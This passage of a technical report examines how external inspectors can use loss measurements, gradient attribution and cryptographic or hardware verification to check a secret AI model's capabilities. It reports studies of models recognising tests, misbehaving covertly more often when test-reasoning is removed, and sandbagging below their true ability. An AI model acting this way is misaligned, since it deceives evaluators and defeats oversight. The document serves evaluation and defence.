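An unexpectedly low loss on new texts is much better evidence that a model knows a subject than a high loss is that it doesn't. A developer can train a model to predict texts on a subject badly without removing its knowledge, but it would be hard to make a model predict the technical details of unfamiliar texts well without teaching it something about the subject.

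### A worked comparison with control texts

The inspector can remove some of these effects by measuring the loss on harmless control texts that match the hazardous ones in length, style and date. Roland and colleagues used general scientific papers as controls and processed them exactly as they did the virology, cybersecurity and nuclear papers. Otherwise, they might have mistaken a model's better prediction of file formatting for greater knowledge of virology.

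Suppose, as a harmless example, that an inspector wants to know whether a hidden model has learned about brewing. They collect 100 passages on brewing and 100 similar passages on baking. They also have a reference model whose training data contained nothing on brewing. The table shows bits per byte:

| Model | Brewing | Baking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
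| Hidden model, base version | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Hidden model, chat version | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The hidden model's base version beats the reference model by 0.17 on brewing. But it also wins by 0.08 on baking, which suggests that it is better at predicting text in general. The remaining 0.09 is the part that is specific to brewing:

$$(0.92 - 0.75) - (0.80 - 0.72) = 0.09$$

Chat training raised both losses by 0.06, so the comparison gives the same result for the chat version. The result would have been different if the developer had trained the model to predict brewing texts badly.

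The number of passages determines how much the inspector can trust the 0.09. Suppose the hidden model's advantage varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 passages of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03, so the result is clearly above zero. With 10 of each, the margin is about 0.09, so the result could be due to chance.

A reference model that lacks only the dangerous knowledge may be hard to find, especially one as capable as the latest systems. The inspector could instead measure both losses on a range of open models and see how the loss on hazardous texts usually falls as the loss on the controls falls. If the hidden model's loss on the hazardous texts is far below this trend, the model probably knows more about the subject than its general ability would explain.

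Texts written after the model was trained remove the problem of memorisation, but the harmless control texts must be equally new. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a protein model had a median perplexity of 3.2 on older proteins from cells, 5.3 on similar proteins released after the model, and 15.3 on viral proteins. An inspector who compared new hazardous texts with old harmless ones would therefore mistake some of the loss caused by newness for a sign that the model doesn't know the subject.

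If suitable new texts don't exist, the inspector can reword old ones. Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms in abstracts of papers that were new to the models, and the perplexity settled within half a standard deviation of its original value. If rewording an old document raises its loss much more than this, the model has probably memorised the wording.

### Scoring an answer or a pair of passages

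Measuring the loss on the answer alone also makes the test more precise. The inspector supplies a question as the prompt and counts only the tokens of the correct answer. If $\ell$ is the total loss on those tokens, the model's probability of giving exactly that answer is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = e^{-\ell}$$

For example, suppose the question is which gas makes bread rise, and the answer is "carbon dioxide". A total loss of 0.5 on that answer means the model gives it a probability of 61%, and a loss of 3 means 5%. Du and colleagues point out that the loss on an answer can differ a lot from the average loss over a whole corpus. A low probability doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since it might be more likely to write "CO2".

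Comparing the right answer with several wrong ones is therefore safer. Huang and colleagues did this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They gave each model the question without the options and counted the option with the highest probability as its answer. This reduced the advantage of models trained on the multiple-choice format.

A related test uses pairs of whole passages. In BrainBench, neuroscientists took descriptions of real experiments and subtly altered the results. The model passes an item if it assigns a lower loss to the true version than to the altered one. As a harmless example, suppose a 30-token passage states that adding salt to dough slows the yeast, and an altered copy states that salt speeds it up. If the total losses are 41.0 and 43.3, the model gives the true version about 10 times the probability of the false one. The average losses per token differ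 only slightly, at 1.37 and 1.44, but almost all the words are the same, so the difference must come from the altered result and its effect on the words that follow.

The score is the share of pairs in which the true version gets the lower loss. With 200 pairs, random guessing will usually score between 43% and 57%. The results should be new, because published ones might be in the model's training data. The alterations need care, because a clumsy one could make the true version easy to pick out without any knowledge of the subject. Building a test like this on hazardous subjects would take a lot of expert time.

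This test is harder to spoil by accident than an average loss. If chat training makes all technical prose a little less probable, it affects both passages equally and the preference stays the same. But a developer could still train a model to prefer false results, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

A high score on BrainBench doesn't show that a model can do research, either. Earlier work had found that small models trained on neuroscience papers could match or beat experts on the test. Luo and colleagues trained 27 such models, each with at most 774 million weights, and gave some of them text with its tokens in reverse order. The reversed models did about as well as the ordinary ones, even though they would write backwards. The test measures knowledge of which results are plausible, whether or not the model can explain them.

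### What questions can measure that loss can't

When the developer's machine calculates a loss, it has the model predict each token from the correct preceding text rather than from the model's own output, so mistakes don't build up as they do in a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6%. If those percentages were token probabilities, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.05, and both models would look nearly perfect.

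Loss also doesn't measure what a model can do by planning, using tools or correcting its own errors. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model may solve a problem this way even if it would give the solution a low probability without the reasoning. The 2024 studies that linked loss to ability used base models from before it was common to train models to reason this way. Training a model to use a laboratory database or to write and run code could make it much more dangerous without improving its predictions of technical papers.

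Asking a model questions doesn't automatically test these abilities. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions and excludes long autonomous tasks. But it also scores how usable the model's open-ended answers are, which a loss can't measure. An inspector can also turn a question into a practical task by giving the model tools and several days to complete it, whereas lengthening a text only adds more tokens to predict.

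Question scores are also easier than losses to compare with human performance, because experts have no bits-per-byte score on a chemistry paper. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a human expert score of 43.3% on a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, and 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A model that is asked questions can refuse, misunderstand the format or deliberately answer wrongly. Measuring loss avoids the first two problems and makes the third less likely, though a developer who expected the test could train a model to do badly on it. Measuring loss also takes little compute. Huang and colleagues found that their correlations stopped improving at about 3 million characters of text, or less than a million tokens, which a large model can process quickly.

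The two tests are most useful together. A model might predict new hazardous texts unusually well compared with the controls and have a lower loss on true technical results than on altered ones, yet do no better than guessing on questions about the subject. The inspector would then have good reason to suspect that the model is more capable than its answers suggest. The next step would be to ask the developer for the base model, or for permission to fine-tune a temporary copy.

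## What can gradient attribution tell an inspector?

Attribution divides responsibility for a model's output among the tokens of the prompt or the model's internal components, such as neurons and attention heads (units that move information from one token to another). An inspector might want to know which words made a model refuse, or whether an answer depended on signs that the model was being tested. Gradient attribution takes little compute, because one backward pass gives a slope for every token and component. But the scores are estimates, and some are badly wrong.

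A gradient is the slope of a single number, so the inspector first has to reduce the model's output to a single number. For refusals, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that a reply begins with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in a set of replies to 11,000 prompts began that way. Another common choice is the difference between the logits of two possible answers.

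### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each token's embedding $e_i$ by the gradient at that token and adds up the products:

$$\text{score}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

Here $f$ is the number the inspector has chosen. The score estimates how much $f$ would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. In the tea-and-coffee model, the gradient of the loss is 0.366 at $x = 2$, so *hot* gets a score of 0.73. Setting $x$ to zero would actually lower the loss by 0.62, from 1.31 to 0.69.

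That error is small because the slope changes little between 0 and 2. The method fails when a function saturates, which means that it rises and then goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function $f$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the only reason that $f$ is 1 instead of 0.

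Language models saturate too. If a model refuses with a probability of 0.999, hardly any small change to the prompt will alter that probability, so every word appears unimportant. Using logits avoids this problem, but functions inside the network can also go flat.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the slope at many points between a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, and the real input $x$. The score for each number in the input is its distance from the baseline multiplied by the average slope along the way:

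$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slopes at four evenly spaced points (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full rise in $f$.

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores for all the inputs always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline. In the tea-and-coffee model, it gives *hot* the 0.62 that gradient times input missed.

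The difference between integrated gradients and gradient times input can be large in real models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports how well the components each method ranks highest reproduce a model's behaviour. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while gradient times input scored 0.14 on all four. The two methods scored almost the same on a grammar task.

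Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose $f$ returns the smaller of its two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Another respected method, based on Shapley values from game theory, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers to the other is somewhat subjective.

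The inspector also has to choose a baseline. For text, researchers usually set every embedding to zero, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a model never learns to treat a zero embedding as missing information.

Like a soft-prompt search, integrated gradients requires an interface that accepts embeddings, because it evaluates gradients at points between the baseline and the real tokens. The developer's machine can do the multiplication and return one score per token, so a 20-token prompt yields 20 numbers instead of 81,920 gradient values.

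### Attribution patching

To find out which internal components matter, researchers compare two prompts that differ in one respect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless test question that asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. The inspector could pair it with a copy that replaces *strangle* with *untie*. If the model refuses the first and answers the second, some of its components must be responsible for the difference.

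The exact test is activation patching. The inspector runs the first prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Each component needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

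Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

1. A forward pass on the first prompt records every component's activation, $a$.
2. A forward pass on the second prompt records the corresponding activations, $a'$.
3. A backward pass on the first prompt gives the slope of the chosen number $M$ with respect to each activation.
4. For each component, the program multiplies the change in activation by the slope:

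$$\Delta M \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Suppose $M$ is the logit for a refusal minus the logit for a helpful reply. A neuron has an activation of 3 for *strangle* and 1 for *untie*, and the slope of $M$ with respect to that activation is 0.8. Replacing the *strangle* activation with the *untie* one would change $M$ by an estimated (1 − 3) × 0.8 = −1.6, so this neuron pushes the model towards refusing.

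The calculation uses activations from both prompts and a gradient at every component, so an interface that returns only input gradients isn't enough. The developer's machine could again return only the scores. An exact check also requires permission to overwrite activations. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) places both attribution patching and gradient-based attribution within grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve full gradients for white-box access.

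Attribution patching is the same kind of straight-line estimate that GCG uses to rank tokens, and it goes wrong for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways it can miss an important component. One is saturation, which is common in attention heads and which they reduce by recalculating the attention step exactly. The other is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2, and an error of about 4% in the second figure could make the estimate zero. They reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time.

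Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient-based estimates of each component's effect with exact interventions on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, the estimates ranked an attention head 27th in importance when it was actually 7th.

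The errors were largest when the model had to recall a fact, a task an inspector might care about most. They ranged from 42% to 69%, compared with 15% to 22% when the model had to pick the right name from a sentence. Zhang and Wang also offer a correction that uses the curvature of the output as well as its slope. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the error from 20% to 4% for names, but only from 53% to 49% for facts.

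An inspector who only wants a shortlist can tolerate such errors by measuring the exact effects of the components with the largest estimates. A follow-up study by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B with about 256 exact checks in each layer. The checks found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Estimating the typical error from some of these checks, and correcting the estimates for unchecked neurons by that amount, lowered the remaining error by 17% to 26%.

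### Which words triggered a refusal?

*EVOREFUSE* (2025) gives an example of input attribution on a refusal. The prompt is a request for a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavor" at a party. Gradient scores for Llama-3.1-8B concentrated on *dangerous* and *explode*, which suggests that those words influenced the model far more than the rest of the sentence did.

An inspector can then remove or replace the suspect words and see whether the model still refuses. Yuan and colleagues did something similar. They used three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to identify likely trigger words, then rephrased the prompt, told the model to ignore the words, or reduced its attention to them. Models complied with more harmless requests, but the changes could also weaken their safeguards.

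For a short prompt, the inspector could delete each token in turn instead of using gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods of this kind, which need only the probability of the reply. Deleting each of 20 tokens takes 20 forward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about as much computation as 150 forward passes, so it saves computation only when the prompt is longer than about 150 tokens. Gradients are therefore most useful for long inputs, such as a conversation or a folder of documents.

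Refusals and other long replies are harder to attribute than single words. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that attribution patching works well for one-token outputs but struggles with behaviour that spans many tokens. Answers from models that reason first are also harder to attribute, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer by influencing the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the answer back through the reasoning steps. On faithfulness tests, which check whether attributions match what the model does, this improved scores by an average of 11% on two sets of questions and 16% on mathematics.

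### Did the answer depend on signs of a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used integrated gradients to find which tokens reveal that a prompt is a test. They asked two small Phi-3 models to label prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", then attributed the difference between the two labels' logits to the tokens in each prompt.

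In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal, and many of them were multiple-choice markers or stiff, formal phrasing. In the larger model, the top 5% carried about 45%, so the signal was more spread out. Singh and Chaudhary then had another model rewrite prompts to remove the telltale features. Across six models, the rewrites changed the label from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" 48% of the time, and adding a steering vector raised that to about 71%.

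These results concern what a model says when asked to identify a test, and don't show that it behaves differently in one. To study that, the inspector should attribute a measure of the behaviour itself, such as the logit of a correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. They could write a second version of the prompt, replacing every suspected sign of a test, and compare the answers. If the answer changes, this comparison shows, without gradients, that it depends on the replaced phrases. Integrated gradients, with the second version as the baseline, can then divide the change among those phrases, and attribution patching can suggest which components respond to them.

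Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that access to a model's internals is necessary because models can be aware that they are being tested. Its best evidence is an experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning about being in a test. Models may also recognise a test without saying so in their reasoning. Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model found this unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

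This is a good argument for letting evaluators see more than replies, but not for gradients in particular. The experiments relied on editing the model's reasoning and on reading or changing activations. Apollo Research mentions gradients only once, when it describes the access that the EU's code expects developers' in-house evaluators to have. Apollo itself recommends access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, activations, and the ability to suppress the model's awareness of a test by steering.

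### Can the scores mislead?

An attribution can look convincing and still be unrelated to what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A useful method should then produce a very different map of the important pixels. Plain gradients did, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, gave almost the same map regardless of the weights.

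Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird in a photograph after much of the network had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird. But the signs of the scores changed, so a ranking that kept the signs no longer matched the original. The input could also dominate the scores for text if some tokens have much larger embeddings than others.

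Whether an attribution method passes a sanity check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes modified checks that guided backpropagation passes. An inspector could still ask the developer to run the same attribution on a copy of the model with random weights. If the same words score highest there, the scores show little about the trained model. This request should be easy to grant because the copy has no trained weights.

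A more fundamental limit comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. People often read a positive score as meaning that a little more of that input would raise the output. A one-variable example shows why this can be wrong. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and two models:

- Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B's output rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$.

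Completeness forces integrated gradients to give $x$ a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 would increase A's output and, if B's decline continues, lower B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any method with completeness and a second property, linearity, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to predict such nearby changes better than random guessing. The proof assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained model. In experiments on real tabular data, though, integrated gradients also performed close to random guessing.

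The plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change, but replacing a word is a large change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. An inspector can do this by trying the actual replacement words.

### Evidence from language models

Most faithfulness tests remove or mask the tokens with the highest scores and measure the effect on the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger gap means that a method better separates the tokens that matter from those that don't:

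| Task | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 61.6 | 1.8 |
| Recalling facts | 14.6 | 8.6 |
| Judging the sentiment of a review | 11.1 | 1.5 |

Integrated gradients did far better when the model answered from a passage than when it recalled a fact, probably because a few words of the passage contain the answer. When a model recalls a fact, the prompt contains only the question, and input attribution can't locate knowledge stored in the weights.

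The tests are imperfect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that altering a text can leave it incoherent and unlike anything the model saw in training. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts. An inspector should therefore try several replacements before trusting a result.

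A more practical test is whether attribution helps someone predict what a model will do. For *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, a model is given ten features of a car and uses at most four of them to decide whether to buy it. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others.

Some of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. When the explanation was truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the other models, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several tools based on activations gave no reliable benefit. That gain is modest for a test in which the features had clear labels and the answer was a single word.

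*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which an AI investigator had to identify hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models. With ordinary chat access it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. None of these tools used gradient attribution, so the study doesn't settle how useful that method is. It also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without helping the investigator, which might ignore them or fail to separate them from noise.

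### Tracing behaviour to training examples

An inspector may also want to know which training texts taught a model something. The basic calculation is the same one that predicts the effect of a small training step, but it uses a training text instead of the demonstration. If the parameter gradients for the text and for the model's answer point in similar directions, training on that text would have made the answer more likely.

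Tracing an answer to training data requires the data itself and parameter gradients, because training changes the weights. The inspector could use their own documents, but a high score wouldn't show that the developer had trained on them. Influence functions are more careful methods that also account for how the rest of the training would adjust. On large models, they depend on approximations that can be brittle, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead compares the probability of each training text after different updates to the weights, but gradient access doesn't let the inspector make those updates.

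### Evidence of capability or a guide to further tests?

An inspector can use attribution to choose further tests. It produces scores whether or not the model's answer is correct. If a model invents the quantities in a secret recipe, integrated gradients will score each word of the question's contribution to them just as precisely as it would for the real recipe. It also cannot distinguish a suffix that supplied an answer from one that elicited knowledge the model already had, since the suffix may receive most of the attribution in both cases.

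Gradient attribution can still lead the inspector to evidence of capability. Suppose a model does badly on technical questions that look like a test, and attribution patching picks out 20 components that respond to the test format. The inspector can replace their activations with values from the same questions in an ordinary format, then score the model on questions not used to choose the components. If accuracy rises well above what the same procedure achieves with 20 random components, the model was probably performing below its true ability. Testers without gradients mostly failed to detect such underperformance in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest. The correct answers would be the evidence, and attribution would reduce the number of components the inspector has to try.

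## How can an inspector check that the returned numbers are true?

The developer's machine calculates the losses and gradients, and the inspector sees only the numbers it sends back. Those numbers could come from a weaker model, from a copy that the developer has trained to forget a dangerous subject, or from no model at all. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial version of this problem called model substitution, in which a company charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. A developer facing a foreign inspection could also substitute a model, though for a different reason.

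The inspector can catch many invented numbers with simple arithmetic, because losses and gradients from the same model must be consistent with each other. Establishing which model produced the numbers is much harder.

### Do the losses and gradients agree?

A gradient is a slope, so the slopes along a path between two inputs must add up to the total change in the loss. For inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$L(b)-L(a)=\int_0^1 \nabla L\big(a+t(b-a)\big)\cdot(b-a)\,dt$$

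Integrated gradients has the completeness property for the same reason.

Take $L(x)=x^2$, whose gradient is $2x$. Between $x=1$ and $x=2$ the loss rises from 1 to 4, a difference of 3. The inspector divides the path into four steps of 0.25 and asks for the gradient in the middle of each:

| $x$ | Gradient | Gradient × 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 2.25 | 0.5625 |
| 1.375 | 2.75 | 0.6875 |
| 1.625 | 3.25 | 0.8125 |
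| 1.875 | 3.75 | 0.9375 |

The last column adds up to 3. The match is exact only because this gradient rises in a straight line. If the inspector uses the gradient at the start of each step instead, four steps give 2.75 and 100 steps give 2.99. If the developer had returned gradients from some other function, such as $3x$, the total would be about 4.5, and more steps would not bring it to 3.

For a language model, $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of two prompts of the same length, and the interface must accept embeddings between them, as it must for integrated gradients. The check also works if the developer returns only swap scores. The inspector gives the model a mixture of two tokens and gradually shifts it from the old token to the new one. The slope along that path is the new token's score minus the old token's score.

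A single path tests only the part of the gradient that points along it. The inspector can therefore add spot checks. They ask for the gradient $g$ at some input $x$, then choose a random direction $v$ and ask for the loss a small distance $h$ to either side:

$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\approx g\cdot v$$

For $x^2$ at $x=1.5$, a central difference with $h=0.1$ gives $(2.56-1.96)/0.2=3$, which is the gradient. The developer has to return $g$ before it knows which direction the inspector will check, so a false gradient will probably fail.

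Neither check works for parameter gradients. The inspector would need the loss at slightly different weights, which gradient access doesn't allow.

An honest developer can also fail this check. Rounding inside the model makes the loss jump without affecting the gradient. Many large models also contain "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens, and the loss can jump when a small change in the input sends a token to a different expert. If the numbers disagree, the inspector should divide the path into shorter pieces. Jumps will cause large errors in only a few pieces, whereas gradients from the wrong model will usually be wrong along most of the path.

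### How close is close enough?

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together.

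*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, in models that turn text into embeddings, changing the batch size altered individual output values by about $10^{-7}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, $10^{-4}$ in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, and up to 0.03 in one form of 8-bit arithmetic. Software can have a larger effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a major update to NVIDIA's software changed a language model's activations by 1–5%.

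The inspector therefore has to set the tolerance for each machine, for instance by sending the same query at different batch sizes and measuring how much the answer varies. If each loss can be wrong by 0.0001, the difference between two losses can be wrong by 0.0002, which is negligible on a path where the loss changes by 3. The spot check is more sensitive because it divides the error by $2h$. The slope can be wrong by 0.001 with $h=0.1$, and by 0.1 with $h=0.001$. A very large $h$ causes a different error, because the slope changes over the distance.

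Passing these checks shows that one function produced both the losses and the gradients, but not that this function is the model in use. A small open model, a copy trained to forget a dangerous subject, or even a simple function like $x^2$ would also pass.

### Which model produced the numbers?

To stop the developer from switching models during the inspection, the inspector can ask for a cryptographic commitment to the weights before revealing any tests. The simplest is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file of weights. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash. The inspector only needs to trust standard cryptography. But a hash doesn't show that the developer used those weights to calculate the returned numbers, and the developer could commit to a decoy model from the start.

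A zero-knowledge proof can show that the returned numbers came from a particular calculation on the committed weights, without revealing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a proof for losses. The developer commits to the weights, the inspector then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. This order suits a test on hazardous texts, because the developer can't retrain the model after seeing them.

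Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a text of 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. They added up timings for separate operations on synthetic data instead of timing a complete proof. The commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on one GPU, so a model with a trillion weights would need about a day and a half at that rate. The inspector must also know the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

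To detect a decoy, the inspector can compare the hidden model with the service that customers use. Comparing only their text is often too weak a test. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models' replies from those of the models' quantised copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Log-probabilities allow much better tests, but many services don't return them.

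An inspector who can measure the hidden model's loss could also use a test from *API-TAIL* (2026), which scores each reply from a service by how surprising it is to the model that supposedly wrote it. The inspector could collect replies from the public service and ask for the hidden model's loss on them. If the hidden model's own replies to a prompt have an average total loss of 200, with a standard deviation of 15, a reply from the service with a loss of 260 is 4 standard deviations above average. The test counts the replies that are more than 3 standard deviations above average and compares the count with the number expected from the genuine model.

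The inspector has to trust that the service treats their prompts like anyone else's. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise test prompts and send them to a different model. The inspector can't make the comparison at all if the developer uses its most capable model only internally.

**Repeating a sample of the calculations.** A trusted facility could repeat some of the calculations with the committed weights. If a share $p$ of the results is false, $k$ random checks will find at least one false result with probability

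$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p=1\%$ of the returned numbers are false, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, even for a standard GCG search with 256,000 losses. But a developer might falsify only one important number, so the facility should always recompute the results that the inspector's conclusions depend on.

This comparison can be exact despite rounding. Cankaya obtained results identical to the last bit by recording the chip type, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Any difference would then count as a failure. Without such records, the inspector could use a statistical test like the one in *DiFR* (2025), which checks whether the differences are small enough to be ordinary numerical noise.

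The developer has to trust the facility not to leak the weights, and the inspector has to trust it to report its results honestly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the trust required by giving the same calculation to several computing providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. This method gives the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. However, every provider needs the weights, so a developer would be unlikely to accept it for a secret model.

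**Attestation.** A secure enclave isolates a computation from the machine's owner and produces an attestation, which is a signed statement of what code ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The chip derives a signing key from secrets the manufacturer put into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads, then signs the hashes. The inspector compares these with the hashes of software they have already examined. The inspector also sends a random number for the enclave to include in the attestation, so that the developer can't reuse an old one.

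The inspector has to trust the chip manufacturer and assume that it isn't colluding with the machine's owner and that the approved software has no security holes. In a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation, and they couldn't inspect all the code.

Attestation can also help to identify a decoy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the evaluation and the deployed service in enclaves and checking that the hashes of the weights and code match. They conclude that secure outside evaluation is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. A state that wanted to cheat would physically possess the machine, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that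 current enclave products give up resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead low.

Scher and Thiergart expect enclaves to become much more complicated when evaluators need access to a model's internals, because the two sides must agree on what code may run and what information may leave the enclave. Gradient access could add fairly little complexity if they allow only a few fixed operations, such as returning a loss or a shortlist of swaps.

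### Designs that avoid mutually trusted chips

One response, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is to add an open-source processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases the processor's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Both states would have to trust that processor.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper, argues that rival states are unlikely to trust the same complex chip, because nobody can prove that it has no hidden flaws. Instead, each side uses its own computers to check the results:

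1. Devices on the data centre's network cables, called taps, hash the traffic going in and out. The inspector receives the hashes but not the traffic.
2. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the taps send to the inspector, so that it can check that they reveal nothing else.
3. The inspector later selects some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data centre.
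4. At least three separate computers in the facility repeat the calculations. The developer trusts one of them, the inspector another, and a third party the third. The result leaves only if they all agree.

A computer in the facility can run the heavy computation on a fast, untrusted chip. It gives the chip the inputs but not the result the developer reported, so the chip can't copy that result.

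This approach could connect the inspected model to the one in use. If the committed weights reproduce the replies in a random sample of customer traffic, they are probably not a decoy. The inspector could then ask for losses and gradients from the same weights. The inspector would still have to trust their own computer, the optical parts, and the guards and sensors that prevent anyone from bypassing the taps, though the optical parts are simple enough for both sides to examine. There would also be a risk for the developer, because the inspector's computer would handle the developer's secret weights inside the sealed facility.

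No one has built the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies the taps in detail and estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. It leaves repeating the calculations to other researchers.

### Has anyone tried this with backward passes?

Most of this work concerns ordinary inference, which needs only a forward pass. The main exceptions are methods for verifying training, because every training step includes a backward pass.

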